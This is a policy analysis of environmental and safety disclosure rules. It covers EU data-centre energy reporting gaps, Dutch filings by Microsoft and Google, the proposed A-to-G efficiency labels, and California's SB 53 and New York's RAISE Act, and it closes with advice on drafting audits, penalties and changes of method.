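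*EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (Mereu, 2026) reports an unnamed Commission official's statement that only half of the 770 data centres required to report had done so this year. In the official report, however, 770 is the number that did report in the first round, including some that didn't have to. If the official meant half of all the data centres required to report, compliance may have improved. If the official meant 385 sites out of about 2,200, it fell to 18%. Before citing a trend, a governance body should find out from the Commission how many data centres were required to report this year and how many of them did.

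The same caution applies to the totals. Stanciuc gives 20.7 TWh of electricity for 2025, while Mereu puts the EU's data-centre consumption in 2024 at 68 TWh, so the database seems to cover less than a third of the electricity used. Stanciuc also reports rises of 26% in electricity and 52% in water in 2024, based on incomplete data. Some of that growth could be due to more sites filing.

### What the Netherlands published

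The Netherlands shows how much disclosure depends on the instructions operators receive. Techzine's *How much energy do Microsoft and Google consume?* reported that the Dutch enterprise agency had received blank forms or no data from the two companies. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden El Boujdaini en Klos* (2026), written answers to the lower house of parliament, the climate minister replied that the companies had supplied what the government asked for. The government's website and forms had told them they could leave out confidential data.

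The delegated regulation requires operators to file everything, even if it then stays secret. The government changed its instructions for 2026 so that a blank form counts as a failure to report. This leads to a warning letter with a deadline, then to steps towards periodic fines. The minister declined to demand the missing figures for earlier years.

According to the Uptime Institute (2025), which advises data-centre operators, 27% of the reporting facilities in the Dutch data gave no figure for energy use. Those facilities had 48% of the floor space. The Green Web Foundation's *An EED update* put the reported energy at less than a quarter of what the foundation expected.

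The agency then published a figure for one very large Microsoft site, near Middenmeer. The site used 1.17 TWh in 2025, about 1% of the Netherlands' electricity, according to DutchReview's *1% of the Netherlands’ electricity is used up by Microsoft’s data centre*. That is an average draw of roughly 134 megawatts, nearly 60 times the average for a site in the European database. If one site of that size began to report, the EU's recorded total could rise by about 6% with no increase in actual electricity use.

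Google won't publish the consumption of its two very large sites in the country because it considers the figures competitively sensitive. Microsoft's disclosure weakens the claim that such figures must always stay secret. Publishing could still hurt Google, since rivals might learn more from the consumption of a company that designs its own chips. But Google could be asked to explain the specific harm, which the EU clause doesn't require it to do.

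The government has other sources. The Dutch minister pointed out that grid operators already know what their customers use and that officials work with them on planning. Statistics Netherlands' *Data centres consume 4.6 percent of the Netherlands’ electricity* used data on grid connections to calculate that data centres received 5,100 gigawatt-hours in 2024. The figure covers only connections where the data centre is the main activity, so it leaves out places such as hospital server rooms. It is still a good independent check on what operators file, but it doesn't help residents who want to know about one site.

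### Labels that show ratios

In September 2026 the Commission proposed labels that will grade data centres from A to G. According to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July draft, the grades cover two ratios. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.15 or less earns an A, and anything above 1.90 gets a G. Water usage effectiveness is litres of water per kilowatt-hour of computing.

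The first labels are due by 15 August 2027. Parliament and the member states had two months to object to the September text, so an official should confirm that it is in force. The law firm Philip Lee notes that everything about an individual site remains confidential except what appears on its label.

Lighthouse Reports rightly objects that efficiency ratios conceal the burden on the grid and the water supply. A site that uses 10 gigawatt-hours and one that uses 1,170 can both have a PUE of 1.2 and the same grade. Ratios are useful for comparing how well two buildings work, but a town deciding whether to accept one needs the total. The Commission already holds both numbers, so adding the total to the label would take almost no work.

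The labels also show how a technical definition can change a result. The July draft measures the energy of computing equipment at the rack, the cabinet that holds the servers, instead of at the power distribution unit that feeds it. This seems to make PUE values slightly worse, although Linklaters expects it to improve them. If a site uses 120 units of energy in total and 100 reach the distribution unit, its PUE is 120 divided by 100, or 1.20. If 2 units are lost on the way to the rack, the new PUE is 120 divided by 98, or 1.22. Either way, a site's grade could change from one draft to the next even if nothing at the site has changed.

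The scheme does not yet require independent verification of the filings. The Commission must review the scheme by the end of 2028 and may then consider auditing some of the data. It is also preparing minimum performance standards and is consulting on them until 14 December 2026, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). Binding limits would give operators a stronger reason to report a favourable PUE, so audits should start before the limits take effect.

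### False statements in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release one of the most powerful models. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results, and say how much third-party evaluators were involved. They don't have to publish the prompts, the token budget or the number of attempts, so a report can comply with the law without giving enough detail to reproduce a safety score.

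The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. "Misleading" could cover selective reporting, even when every published score is accurate. The ban doesn't extend to energy, water or user numbers, although general consumer and securities law may cover some of those.

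SB 53 handles redactions fairly well. A developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why. It must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator can obtain the missing passages later. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, went further on methods. It required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, and it banned knowingly false or materially misleading statements in the required documents. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The record-keeping duty may not have survived in the amended text, so this needs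 checking before anyone relies on it. The duty would be worth copying either way, since keeping records is a small burden on developers and reveals nothing to their rivals.

The main international effort on environmental figures outside the EU is the UN AI Environmental Transparency Initiative of June 2026, which is voluntary. A voluntary scheme can spread a common definition quickly, and a legislature can later make that definition compulsory. But companies with good figures have the most reason to join, so a governance body shouldn't treat the average of those that report as the industry average.

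### Choices for the drafter

The rules described above answer the main drafting questions in different ways:

| Rule | Who can see the method | Who chooses it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good laboratory practice | Inspectors | The laboratory, often from official guidelines | Government inspections |
| EU food-safety studies | The public, except approved secrets | The company, often from official guidelines | EFSA assesses the studies |
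| SEC guidance | Investors | The company | None required |
| EU ESG ratings | The public | The rating agency | A regulator supervises the agency |
| EU data-centre scheme | The public; filings by site stay secret | The EU | None yet |
| California's SB 53 | The public, with redactions | The developer | None required |

A drafter can set rules between full publication and full secrecy. The method can nearly always be public, because a statement like "we read the meters in every hall and divided by all user prompts" gives away very little. The figure should be public unless the company shows, as EFSA requires, that releasing it would cause the company specific harm. Anything kept secret should still go to the regulator. The secrecy should expire, because last year's electricity use is much less valuable to a competitor than next year's plans. For details that could help someone build a weapon,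 the rule can adopt the confidential review that STREAM recommends.

A fixed method makes figures comparable, but it can go out of date or reward the wrong thing. A declared method, which the company chooses and explains, adapts more easily but can leave a regulator with ten careful figures that it can't compare. The right choice depends on how settled the measurement is. Electricity meters are well understood, so a rule can fix what counts and require both the total and the number of prompts. Methods for testing dangerous abilities still change every few months, so the rule there should require a full description and, to make at least one number comparable, a result on one common test with a set budget. Google had four defensible figures for the energy of a Gemini prompt, from 0.10 to 0.24 Wh. A fixed method would have produced a single figure, while a declared method would still allow all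 four, each labelled.

An audit requirement should specify the kind of check, or a company can satisfy it by paying someone to read its description of the method. For a total such as electricity, the auditor should inspect the meters and recompute the result. Regulators can keep the cost down by auditing the largest sites every year and a random sample of the rest. They could sensibly start with the 55 sites above 10 megawatts in the European database. Random selection matters for the others because an operator that knows it won't be audited has less reason to be careful. If the regulator audits 5% of the smaller sites each year, each has about a 23% chance of being audited at least once in five years.

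Penalties have to make sense beside the chance of being caught:

expected penalty = chance of detection × fine

If a regulator detects one false statement in twenty, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million amounts to an expected $50,000, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. A fine of 3% of turnover, as in the AI Act, would come to an expected $15 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue. Detecting one in two would increase either figure tenfold, which is a good argument for paying for audits before raising the fines.

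The rule should punish failure to file and blank forms more reliably than honest mistakes. If a company faces a large fine for an error but nothing for filing late, its lawyers will advise it to file nothing. A company that finds and corrects its own error should pay little or no fine, or it will stop looking for errors. The authority can also announce in advance a default value for missing figures, set high enough that companies prefer to measure.

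Finally, the rule should cover changes in method, since methods will change. SB 53 gives large developers 30 days to publish a material change to their safety framework, with a justification. A developer that changes how it calculates a figure should do more than give notice; it should calculate at least one year by both the old and the new method. Suppose a developer reports 100 gigawatt-hours for 2026, then leaves out its idle machines and reports 88 for 2027. If the new method gives 80 for 2026, consumption rose by 10%, but a regulator without that figure would record a fall of 12%.
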